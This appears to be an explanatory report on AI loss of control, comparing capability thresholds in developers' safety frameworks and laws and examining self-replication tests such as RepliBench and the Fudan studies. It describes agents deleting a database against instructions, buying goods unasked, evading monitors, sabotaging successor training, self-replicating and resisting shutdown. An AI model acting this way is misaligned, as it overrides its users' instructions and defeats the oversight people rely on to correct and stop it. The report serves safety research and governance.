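# Capability thresholds and loss of control: how dangerous AI capabilities combine

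## What loss of control means and what a capability threshold is for

In AI safety and regulation, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Nobody has a direct test for it, so developers test their models for abilities that could contribute to it, such as copying themselves to new machines, evading the people and programs that oversee them, breaking into computer networks, and doing AI research without human help. Many developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company will handle severe risks. These frameworks usually contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a stronger argument that the model is safe.

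A positive result on one of these tests, taken alone, implies little about whether people could lose control of the model. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when it had the opportunity. (Weights are the numbers that training produces; whoever has them can run the model.) Whether people could lose control of that model also depends on what counts as losing control, whether the model would do the same outside the laboratory, what it could reach from the new server, and whether anyone could find the copy and switch it off.

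### Two definitions

Two definitions of loss of control have broad official backing, and they differ over how severe the loss must be. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary rulebook that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It defines the risk as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a much stricter definition, which covers only cases where nobody controls the AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control". That wording left open whether loss of control includes cases where recovery is possible but ruinously expensive.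 Bengio and colleagues now include those cases, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older wording.

The choice of definition can determine whether an incident counts as a loss of control. In one case, a coding agent deleted a live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, apply both definitions to this case in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. The deletion was a loss of control on a literal reading of the Code, since the user could not reliably direct the agent, but not by the standard of the 2025 Report, because regaining control was simple.

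To do this, the agent only had to be able to run database commands and be unreliable. It did not need to copy itself, deceive anyone or recognise a test, so a developer guarding against loss of control in the Code's literal sense would mostly measure how dependably a model follows instructions. To meet the Report's definition, the same agent would have had to keep running after people tried to stop it. It would have needed copies on machines they did not know about, a way to act unnoticed, or some control over the systems they would use to shut it down. Self-replication, stealth and hacking are relevant because they could provide these. A test showing that a model can copy itself is therefore important under the Report's definition and close to irrelevant under the Code's.

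Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant the literal reading. The Code reserves the term "systemic risk" for risks with a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale, and one deleted database hardly qualifies. This seems right, though the limit comes from the definition's context in the Code and not from its wording. Other definitions draw the line elsewhere. The definition in a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025 has several alternatives, one of which covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control by its outcome, as a system straying so far outside its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted results. Under that definition, whether the deleted database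 counts may depend on whether the company kept a backup, which is a fact about the company and not about the model.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that the literature on loss of control rarely establishes what control is before discussing its loss. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control then depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. An engineer, for example, can lose control of one program while the company keeps control of its business. People can also lose control of something they care about, such as the food supply, because it is disrupted, even if no AI system gains control of it. Because this definition is so broad, it is little help in deciding how capable a model must be before a developer should worry. Chin and colleagues themselves say that systems far below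 superhuman intelligence can already cause such losses.

### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, the AI system evades or opposes human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions, out of trust or because competitors are doing the same, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes adversarial from accidental cases. One of its accidental cases is a society that has depended on AI systems for so long that it has lost the skills to live without them, or cannot agree to switch them off. Another is a group of agents whose automated competition for resources drains an energy system or a financial market before humans can intervene. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes cases by speed, contrasting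 a quick, open takeover with threats and weaknesses that accumulate until a trigger causes loss of control.

Capability thresholds mostly miss passive loss of control, because nearly all the abilities that developers test for are ones that the active form would require. A ministry could come to depend so heavily on a model that it could no longer stop using it, even if the model could not replicate, hack or deceive. The model would only need to be useful and dependable. The *Singapore Consensus* counts both forms as loss of control, whereas Bengio and colleagues confine their main discussion to the active form.

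*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) distinguishes control from alignment. A model is aligned with its developer if it robustly pursues the objectives the developer intends. Such alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, because good enough safety measures might contain a misaligned model. An active loss of control therefore normally requires both that the model is misaligned and that the safety measures fail to contain it.

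### Three degrees

Earlier writing tended to treat loss of control as all or nothing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts that more recent work allows for intermediate and chronic forms. Stix and colleagues give the most detailed scale. They read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. Their scale sorts events into three degrees.

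- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. A user told OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and it went ahead and bought the goods without asking.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, and recovery is slow.
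- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The example is human extinction, after which nobody is left to regain anything.

Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues at Apollo based this line on the $1 billion figure that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data became a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. All 12 scenarios with damage estimates are above the line, and the lowest estimate is around $30 billion. Eight of them are classed as bounded loss of control and four as strict. This suggests that they do not regard deviation as loss of control.

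The scale has a weakness that matters for self-replication. It is supposed to have two dimensions, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). But the Apollo group lacked separate figures for persistence and used the same dollar estimate for both, so in practice the scenarios fall along a single line. They acknowledge that the proxy is imperfect and the boundaries inexact. A model that copied itself beyond anyone's reach and then did very little, which is roughly the situation a successful copying test brings to mind, would be highly persistent and not at all severe. The scenarios with dollar estimates don't show where to put such a model.

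### Capability, propensity, affordance and permission

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its cloud account so that the agent can put new versions of the company's software online. Four facts about this arrangement affect whether the company could lose control of the agent.

**Capability** is what the model can do when testers prompt it well, equip it with tools and get it to try. A capability test might check whether the agent can, on request, rent a new machine through the account, copy a large set of files to it and start a program there. **Propensity** is what the model tends to do in realistic conditions. A propensity test might check whether the agent, when a job runs out of memory on a Friday night, stops and reports the problem or rents three more machines that nobody asked for.

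An **affordance** is a resource or channel through which the model can act. Here it is the cloud account, with its login details and network connection. Stix and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Without that access, it cannot use its ability to do these things. **Permission** is what the company authorises the agent to do with the account. The company might allow the agent to start machines in a test area, within a monthly budget, but forbid it to create new users.

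The deleted database shows why affordance and permission should be kept distinct. The user's instruction had withdrawn permission to change anything, but the agent could still alter the database. If the cloud provider's software refuses forbidden requests, a restriction on permission effectively reduces the agent's affordances, but a restriction that exists only as an instruction depends on the model's propensity to follow instructions.

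In a laboratory copying test, researchers supply the affordance by giving the model servers to copy to. A successful test shows that the model has the capability under those conditions. It gives at most a hint of the model's propensity, and no evidence of what a particular company will let the model reach. The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 affordances and other circumstances as possible sources of systemic risk. It defines a source as a factor that might give rise to the risk "alone or in combination with other factors", but the lists do not show which combinations are enough to do so.

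### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The practice of acting on test results developed during 2023. That May, Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test models both for dangerous capabilities and for the tendency to use them. In September, Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, which set the safeguards required at each level of capability. The UK government encouraged other developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

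A framework needs some quantity to trigger action, and there are three main candidates. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes the drawbacks of each.

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used in training. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers can measure compute easily, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the threshold can miss small, dangerous models and catch large, harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum would use compute thresholds at best as a first filter.

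The risk threshold, at the other end, is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, which is what people care about. Aviation regulators set this kind of limit when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such record for severe losses of control, they may face kinds of failure that nobody has seen before, and the outcome depends heavily on the people and institutions around the model. Someone would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is not a technical question.

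Capability thresholds fall between compute thresholds and risk thresholds, and by February 2025 they had become the most common kind in safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as a compromise because they are closer to the harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk, but are still a proxy that can miss how people will use a system after release.

The proxy is more indirect for some harms than for others. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen. A malicious person has to supply the motive and do the laboratory work, but it is reasonable to assume that such people exist, so the model's ability translates fairly directly into risk. In active loss of control, there may be no malicious person. The propensity then has to come from the model, and the affordances have to come from whoever deploys it, unless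 the model can obtain them for itself. Bengio and colleagues say such a scenario requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity, but a capability threshold measures only the capabilities.

A capability threshold is more useful for ruling out a harm than for showing that a model is dangerous. If a harm requires some ability, and a thorough test finds that the model lacks it, then the model's propensities and affordances make no difference to that harm. This is an inability argument, and supporting it is the main use of a capability threshold. Once a model crosses the threshold, the argument no longer applies, but crossing it does not show that the model is dangerous, so the developer has to examine everything the threshold left out. The argument also depends on agreement about which abilities the harm requires.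 Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities are necessary for loss of control, or at what level they become critical. Bengio and colleagues add that capabilities may interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand well, so even with an agreed threshold it could be hard to tell whether a model had crossed it.

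## How safety frameworks write thresholds for loss of control

Developers base their capability thresholds for loss of control on the abilities they think the harm requires, and they have reached different conclusions. Some thresholds depend on a single ability, usually autonomous replication, meaning that a model can obtain resources, run copies of itself and keep them running without human help. Others require several abilities at once. An Anthropic threshold also depends on how much access people have given the model. The same model can therefore cross one company's threshold and stay well below another's.

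Most frameworks concentrate on dangers other than loss of control. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies that 12 developers had published by December 2025. The most common threats listed were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only Naver and xAI listed loss of control by name. Google DeepMind listed misalignment, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, listed autonomous replication.

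### From threat model to safeguard

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to models from its Google DeepMind laboratory, bases its thresholds on threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a model could come to cause a given harm. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out which abilities a model would need to follow them. It then defines a critical capability level as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause the harm.

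Suppose the harm is that a model working inside the company secretly weakens the safety training of its successor. The model would need enough situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and what setting it is in) to know which changes matter, and enough stealth (the ability to act against overseers' wishes without their noticing) to get those changes past reviewers. A threshold for this harm would therefore include both capabilities but not replication, since the model would not have to copy itself to another machine.

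Google's main thresholds are its critical levels, and it has added lower thresholds as warnings. Version 3.1 of its framework introduced tracked capability levels, at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, but not below tracked levels. It assesses models at intervals, so without an alert threshold a new version of a model could pass the critical level between two assessments. An alert threshold can draw on test results, expert opinion and other evidence.

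Google runs early warning evaluations, which test the abilities in the threat model, to find out how close a model is to a level. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power to bring out its full ability, which researchers call elicitation, so that the results reflect what other people could build with it. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

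This schedule is better suited to addressing misuse than loss of control. Most malicious users have to wait for the release, but a misaligned model could do damage as soon as the company's own staff start using it. Google requires a review before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, but only for models that have reached a capability level. The only fixed deadline for checking whether a model has reached one is its external release. Before then, Google applies the process "as appropriate".

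When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how near it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans combine security measures, which make the weights harder to steal, with deployment measures such as monitoring the model or limiting what it can access. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead. A model that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable.

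If a model has not reached any of the levels, Google treats the risk as acceptable on the basis of an inability argument. This argument works only if the list of levels is complete. A harm that can come about by several paths has a separate minimal set of abilities for each path, and a model that lacks one set may have another. Google would have to find every path, but its framework covers the "main foreseeable" ones.

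Some of the published levels also depart from the definition. One of Google's two critical levels for AI research applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. That describes something that has already happened at the company rather than a set of abilities, so nobody could establish it by testing a model before use.

### Thresholds built on one ability

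Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. If a model had reached it, the company would have had to apply stronger safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that Anthropic had also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation but no automatic change in safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had chosen replication partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and made the change after concluding that the level it had set did not call for the stronger safeguards. The table of thresholds in version 3.4, from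 July 2026, has no entry for replication.

In Anthropic's judgement, the original threshold would have triggered too early. This is a predictable fault in a threshold that tests for one ability but not for propensity or stealth.

Magic's threshold is more specific. It applies to a model that, given its own weights and a prompt to do so, could keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to create any number of copies. Because the threshold assumes the affordance (the weights) and the propensity (the prompt), testers can measure ability separately. That ability combines several skills, since the model would have to break into systems, turn what it stole into money and manage servers. A model that was excellent at managing servers could still fail for lack of money.

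The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets no threshold for replication. It sets thresholds only for "tracked categories", and a capability must meet five criteria to become one. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm, tests must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI studies replication as a "research category" but has not yet set a threshold for it, because the company thought the threat models were not mature enough.

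To meet OpenAI's demanding definition of the category, a model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. It must be able to do all this "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories", which are hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

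The last condition presumably prevents double counting, since a model with strong hacking ability would already face the safeguards for cybersecurity. Read literally, though, it excludes a model that supports its copies by hacking, which is the model Magic's threshold describes. To meet OpenAI's definition, a model would have to do enormous damage with none of the abilities that OpenAI considers most dangerous. Such a model is hard to imagine, so a threshold worded this way might never trigger.

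xAI also relied on a single measure, but a measure of propensity. In the loss-of-control part of its framework, as METR quotes it, the company accepts a model for deployment if its dishonesty rate is below one in two on MASK. This benchmark compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Anyone with the benchmark can check the result, which is a real advantage. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, and the score gives no indication of whether the model could escape anyone's control. xAI said it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks.

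### Bundles of abilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes one dangerous combination: strong hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A model with both might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and limit every other risk. The framework therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches its High threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, points out that no other category triggers such safeguards. Hacking ability alone triggers them, even though autonomy is part of the reason for requiring them.

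In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. It makes the combination of capabilities part of the threshold for loss of control. Its three tiers are meant to reflect a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential to take unsanctioned action.

At Tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of an expert, and it deceives people only in narrow scenarios where the prompt pushes it to. At Tier 2, it does long and complex work about as well as a human expert. It can also reliably evade detection by various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. At Tier 3, it outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. It is also so stealthy that monitoring cannot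 reliably show whether it is evading human control.

Each tier therefore has one condition about how well the model works and another about how well it deceives or hides. Unsanctioned action appears mainly in the examples, such as a Tier 3 model that acquires resources against active countermeasures. OpenAI does not state how the conditions combine. It writes "OR" in capitals between alternatives in the tiers for cyberattacks, but puts one sentence after another in the tiers for loss of control. The natural reading is that a model must meet both conditions.

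On that reading, the tiers fit only models whose abilities rise together. A model's capability profile is its set of levels on several dangerous capabilities, and these levels can be uneven. A model might hide its actions well enough for Tier 3 but be no better than a junior programmer at everything else. It would fail the work condition for both Tier 2 and Tier 3 and count as Tier 1, even though its stealth is the ability that would most worry its overseers. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except on the risks of self-improvement, and expects them to change substantially.

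OpenAI cannot test for a tier directly, so it runs proxy evaluations and decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached the next tier. A low score can help rule out the tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. Staff therefore also consider the work of expert testers and outside evaluators before making what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment. They treat the results of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

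OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule this out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, reports that further evaluations had led the company to conclude that Astra did meet it. In this case, the cautious rule gave OpenAI more than three weeks of extra warning.

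Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness is similarly cautious. It concerns a model's instrumental reasoning, meaning its reasoning about the means to an end. A model reaches the level if this reasoning gives it enough awareness of its setting, and enough stealth to get around basic oversight, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" unless Google adds safeguards. The model needs both abilities, because overseers would catch it if it couldn't hide its actions, even if it knew it was in a test, and it would eventually act while being watched if it couldn't tell when that was happening.

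Because the level is worded as "cannot rule out", whether a model reaches it depends partly on Google's evidence. Two teams with different evidence could reach different verdicts on the same model, and a team that had done little testing would be less able to rule anything out. This bias towards caution is sensible if the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous model. The wording also means that no test score corresponds to the level.

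Version 3.0 of Google's framework, from September 2025, also included a higher, illustrative second level, at which Google could not detect or rule out the danger even while monitoring the model's outputs and reasoning. Version 3.1 drops the second level and keeps the first, now as a tracked level. When a model reaches the tracked level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk from misalignment and adds safeguards if that risk is unacceptable. It may also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities the harm would require.

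Google requires a safety case only at critical levels, and all the critical levels in this part of the framework concern AI research. Even an extremely stealthy model would not reach a critical level for misalignment unless it could also greatly speed up or automate AI research. This amounts to a view about which abilities a severe loss of control requires, and the framework contains little argument for it.

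### Ability combined with access

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings depends partly on how people use the systems. It applies when people rely heavily on the systems and have given them extensive access to sensitive assets, and when the systems have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for autonomous, goal-directed work. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to be most relevant in the near term to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves. Those systems might be able to influence the training of their successors and the evidence people use to judge their safety.

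The required ability is only moderate because people have given the model access. A model that already reviews a company's training code does not need to break in, so competent programming could be enough for an act of sabotage that would require expert hacking at a company where the model lacks that access. A threshold that ignores access has to be set high enough that the model could obtain access for itself, which is perhaps why OpenAI's Tier 3 describes a model that outperforms the best human experts.

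Anthropic's threshold, like Magic's, leaves out propensity. It covers what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal", whether deliberately or by accident. Propensity matters afterwards, when the developer has to argue that the systems are safe. While the risk is merely plausible, that argument can rest mainly on the limits of the systems' abilities. Later, Anthropic expects the argument to combine restrictions on access, monitoring, tests showing that the models cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that they have no propensity to deceive or sabotage.

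Because the threshold includes access, a model can cross it without changing if the company gives it more responsibility. Repeating the capability tests would not reveal this, so someone has to track what the model can access and how much people depend on its work. The company can also bring the model back below the threshold by removing access, which would not work if the threshold were based on ability alone.

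But nearly every condition is a matter of judgement. Anthropic puts no number on "highly relied on", "extensive access" or "moderate capacity", and says it cannot yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. The strongest response is a recommendation to the whole industry, not a unilateral commitment. It calls on developers to make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee that it will. It plans to describe its systems' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular public reports.

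### The conditions side by side

| Threshold | What must be true at once | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replication (2023 to 2024) | The model can replicate and adapt autonomously | Stronger safeguards |
| Magic, replication | Given its weights and a prompt, the model can keep itself running through cybercrime **and** fund any number of copies | Strong mitigations |
| OpenAI, replication (research category, 2025) | The model can survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources **and** commit crimes that cause severe harm **and** do so without any tracked capability | Possible promotion to a tracked category |
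| xAI, honesty | The model's dishonesty rate on MASK is one in two or higher | The model fails a criterion for deployment |
| OpenAI, loss of control, Tier 1 | The model reliably completes complex tasks at below expert level **and** deceives in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios | For every tier, no deployment unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI, loss of control, Tier 2 | The model does sustained work at expert level **and** reliably evades detection by a variety of methods | As for Tier 1 |
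| OpenAI, loss of control, Tier 3 | The model outperforms the best experts **and** works alone for long periods **and** is too stealthy for monitoring to rule out evasion | As for Tier 1 |
| Google, stealth and situational awareness (tracked level) | The model understands its setting **and** can get around basic oversight, **and** Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine control | Periodic risk assessments, with more safeguards if necessary |
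| Anthropic, misaligned systems (2026) | People rely heavily on the systems **and** give them extensive access, **and** the systems are moderately autonomous **and** moderately capable of subterfuge, so that catastrophic sabotage is plausible | A public account of the risk and, as an industry recommendation, a strong argument that sabotage will not occur |

Two hypothetical models show how much the form of a threshold matters. The first, a copier, can on request rent servers, install itself on them and keep the copies running for weeks with money from its testers. It is bad at hiding and has no access to anything sensitive. The second, an insider, cannot copy itself and programs about as well as an ordinary engineer. But it reviews most of the code used to train its company's next model, and it can occasionally get a harmful change past the human reviewers.

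The copier might well cross a threshold for replication alone, such as Anthropic's 2023 threshold. It would not cross Magic's, because it cannot fund itself, or Google's, because it cannot hide. The insider would not cross any replication threshold. It would probably also fall short of OpenAI's Tier 2, because it evades detection only occasionally. It might reach Google's tracked level, and it closely fits Anthropic's 2026 threshold.

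The insider seems more dangerous than the copier. The hosting company can turn off the copier's servers once someone notices them, but a hidden change to the next model could outlast the insider. A developer that set a threshold only for replication would restrict the copier and release the insider.

Still, such a threshold is easier to check. Two independent testers would probably agree on whether the copier can copy itself, and an outsider could show that a company had ignored the result. The testers could easily disagree about whether the insider's capacity for subterfuge is "moderate" or its access "extensive". The company usually settles such questions itself, about a model that it wants to use or sell. A vague threshold may therefore constrain a company less than a precise one, even if the vague one describes the danger better.

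Bundling abilities into one threshold also makes it easier for a developer to argue that a model falls below it. If the threshold requires three abilities, the developer needs to show only that one is missing. That is legitimate only if the harm requires all three. If the threshold includes an ability that the harm does not require, a model can become dangerous before reaching it. OpenAI's tiers carry this risk, since a model that is stealthy enough or has enough access may not need to work at expert level to escape control.

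### What the law requires

Legal rules explain some of this variety, because they require developers to set thresholds without specifying where. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including loss of control. They must define the tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached, so a developer always has to describe a model more dangerous than its current one.

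The Code names several possible origins of loss of control, including misalignment, self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking, but it does not prescribe a combination. A tier based only on a dishonesty rate, like xAI's criterion, would not satisfy the Code's requirement about capabilities. Access, as in Anthropic's threshold, could presumably count as one of the other suitable measures. OpenAI's tiers are clearly about capabilities, but it is less clear whether anyone can measure the "nuanced situational awareness" in Tier 3.

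California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Covered incidents include a model, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

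The Californian definition is narrower than the Code's because it requires a risk of great damage from one incident, so a slow, passive loss of control would not qualify. The Code's definition does not depend on what happens after people lose control. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework combines the two definitions. It keeps the Code's wording and adds evasion of a developer's or user's controls, along with the crimes on the Californian list.

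Legal requirements have also left OpenAI with two standards. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet those requirements, uses roughly the Californian scale of harm and has tiers for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework, which describes the company's own approach, sets a far higher bar for severe harm and leaves replication and the undermining of safeguards among its research categories. The law seems to have required OpenAI to write thresholds before the company considered the science ready for them.

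Companies are still revising these texts. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research twice between April and July 2026 and says the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices at the end of September.

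The second version of the Preparedness Framework called for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company also expanded its monitoring and began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. These are safeguards against loss of control, but the company attributes them to the incident and to signs that Astra might have crossed a threshold for hacking, and does not mention its loss-of-control tiers.

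## Self-replication taken apart

Several companies have set a separate threshold for autonomous replication, and since 2024 some research groups have announced that models can already do it. These announcements are hard to compare because a model has to complete many different tasks to replicate without help, and most tests cover only some of them.

### Four parts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, divides replication into four parts. The model has to obtain its weights, obtain computing power, get a copy running on the new machine, and keep it running. Obtaining computing power usually takes money, and keeping the copy running may mean resisting shutdown by a cloud provider, the machine's owner or the police.

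The difficulty of the first part depends mostly on the developer. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers, so replication would have to begin with a theft. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and so can the model itself if it has an internet connection. Two models of equal ability can therefore have very different chances of replicating, and a test of ability alone would not reveal the difference.

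The fourth part, avoiding removal, differs from the others because it never ends. After installing itself on a machine once, a model has to keep avoiding removal, possibly by people who are learning how it works. METR includes this in its definition of rogue replication, which is models' ability to "acquire, maintain, and evade shutdown of the resources they need" to operate independently of humans. Two of those three conditions apply after the model has acquired its resources.

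### RepliBench

The UK institute tests the four parts with a benchmark called RepliBench. Its tasks include simplified versions of passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

Results varied across the tasks behind these averages. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to get copies onto new machines and keep access to them. If the tasks were spread evenly over the four parts, a model could score 50% without ever getting a copy to run. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete the parts in sequence without anyone noticing.

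The institute's definition of self-replication also doesn't match its test. The *Trends Report* defines self-replication as models creating copies of themselves without an explicit prompt to do so, which is partly a matter of propensity. RepliBench measures how well models perform tasks that testers set, so the 60% score reflects only ability. The institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

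### The Fudan studies

A few months before those results, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai had reported that weaker models succeeded at one of the parts of self-replication that the RepliBench models struggled with. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told each of two models to make a running copy of itself on the local device, and did not intervene after that. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five.

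The set-up probably explains most of the difference. Each model started in a folder that held its own weights and the program that let it use tools. In the main trials, the copy ran on the same machine as the original, which had enough processors for both. The group had first got a copy running on a second machine on a local network, but moved to one isolated machine for safety. The model had to work out what the files did, start the right programs and deal with errors, but it did not have to search for its weights, pay for anything or break into anyone else's computer.

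Even that was not trivial in 2024. In three trials, the Llama system never worked out how to replicate. In one failed trial, a system tried to resolve a conflict by shutting down its own model server, which stopped the system itself from running.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on a harder version of the task. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials, including one with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. The copy had to run in a separate virtual machine, which the model had to get by logging in to a service. But the instruction included the service's address and login details, and the machine came with a suitable processor. The weights were again available, along with scripts for starting the model. The group gave no step-by-step procedure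 and deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements so that the model would have to notice the gap. A trial counted as a success if the copy was running and answered a greeting.

Pan and colleagues present this as a challenge to Google and OpenAI, which had reported that their models could manage only a few of the steps. They suspect that the companies failed to bring out their models' full ability. That may be part of the explanation, but the tests also simplified different parts of the task. According to the group's own comparison, Google's and METR's tests involved commercial cloud platforms and OpenAI's involved a Bitcoin wallet, and the model then had to install a small model such as Mistral-7B instead of a copy of itself. The Fudan tests used the model's own weights but replaced the cloud platform with a stand-in. A model could pass one kind of test and fail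 the other, so the results do not really conflict.

Success rates in the Fudan tests also correlated with scores on LiveBench, a broad benchmark of general ability, at 0.69 across the models. This suggests that once testers have supplied the weights and the machine, self-replication mostly requires competence with computers. Almost any model worth releasing would now cross a threshold set at this level, so it would not help a developer identify the dangerous ones.

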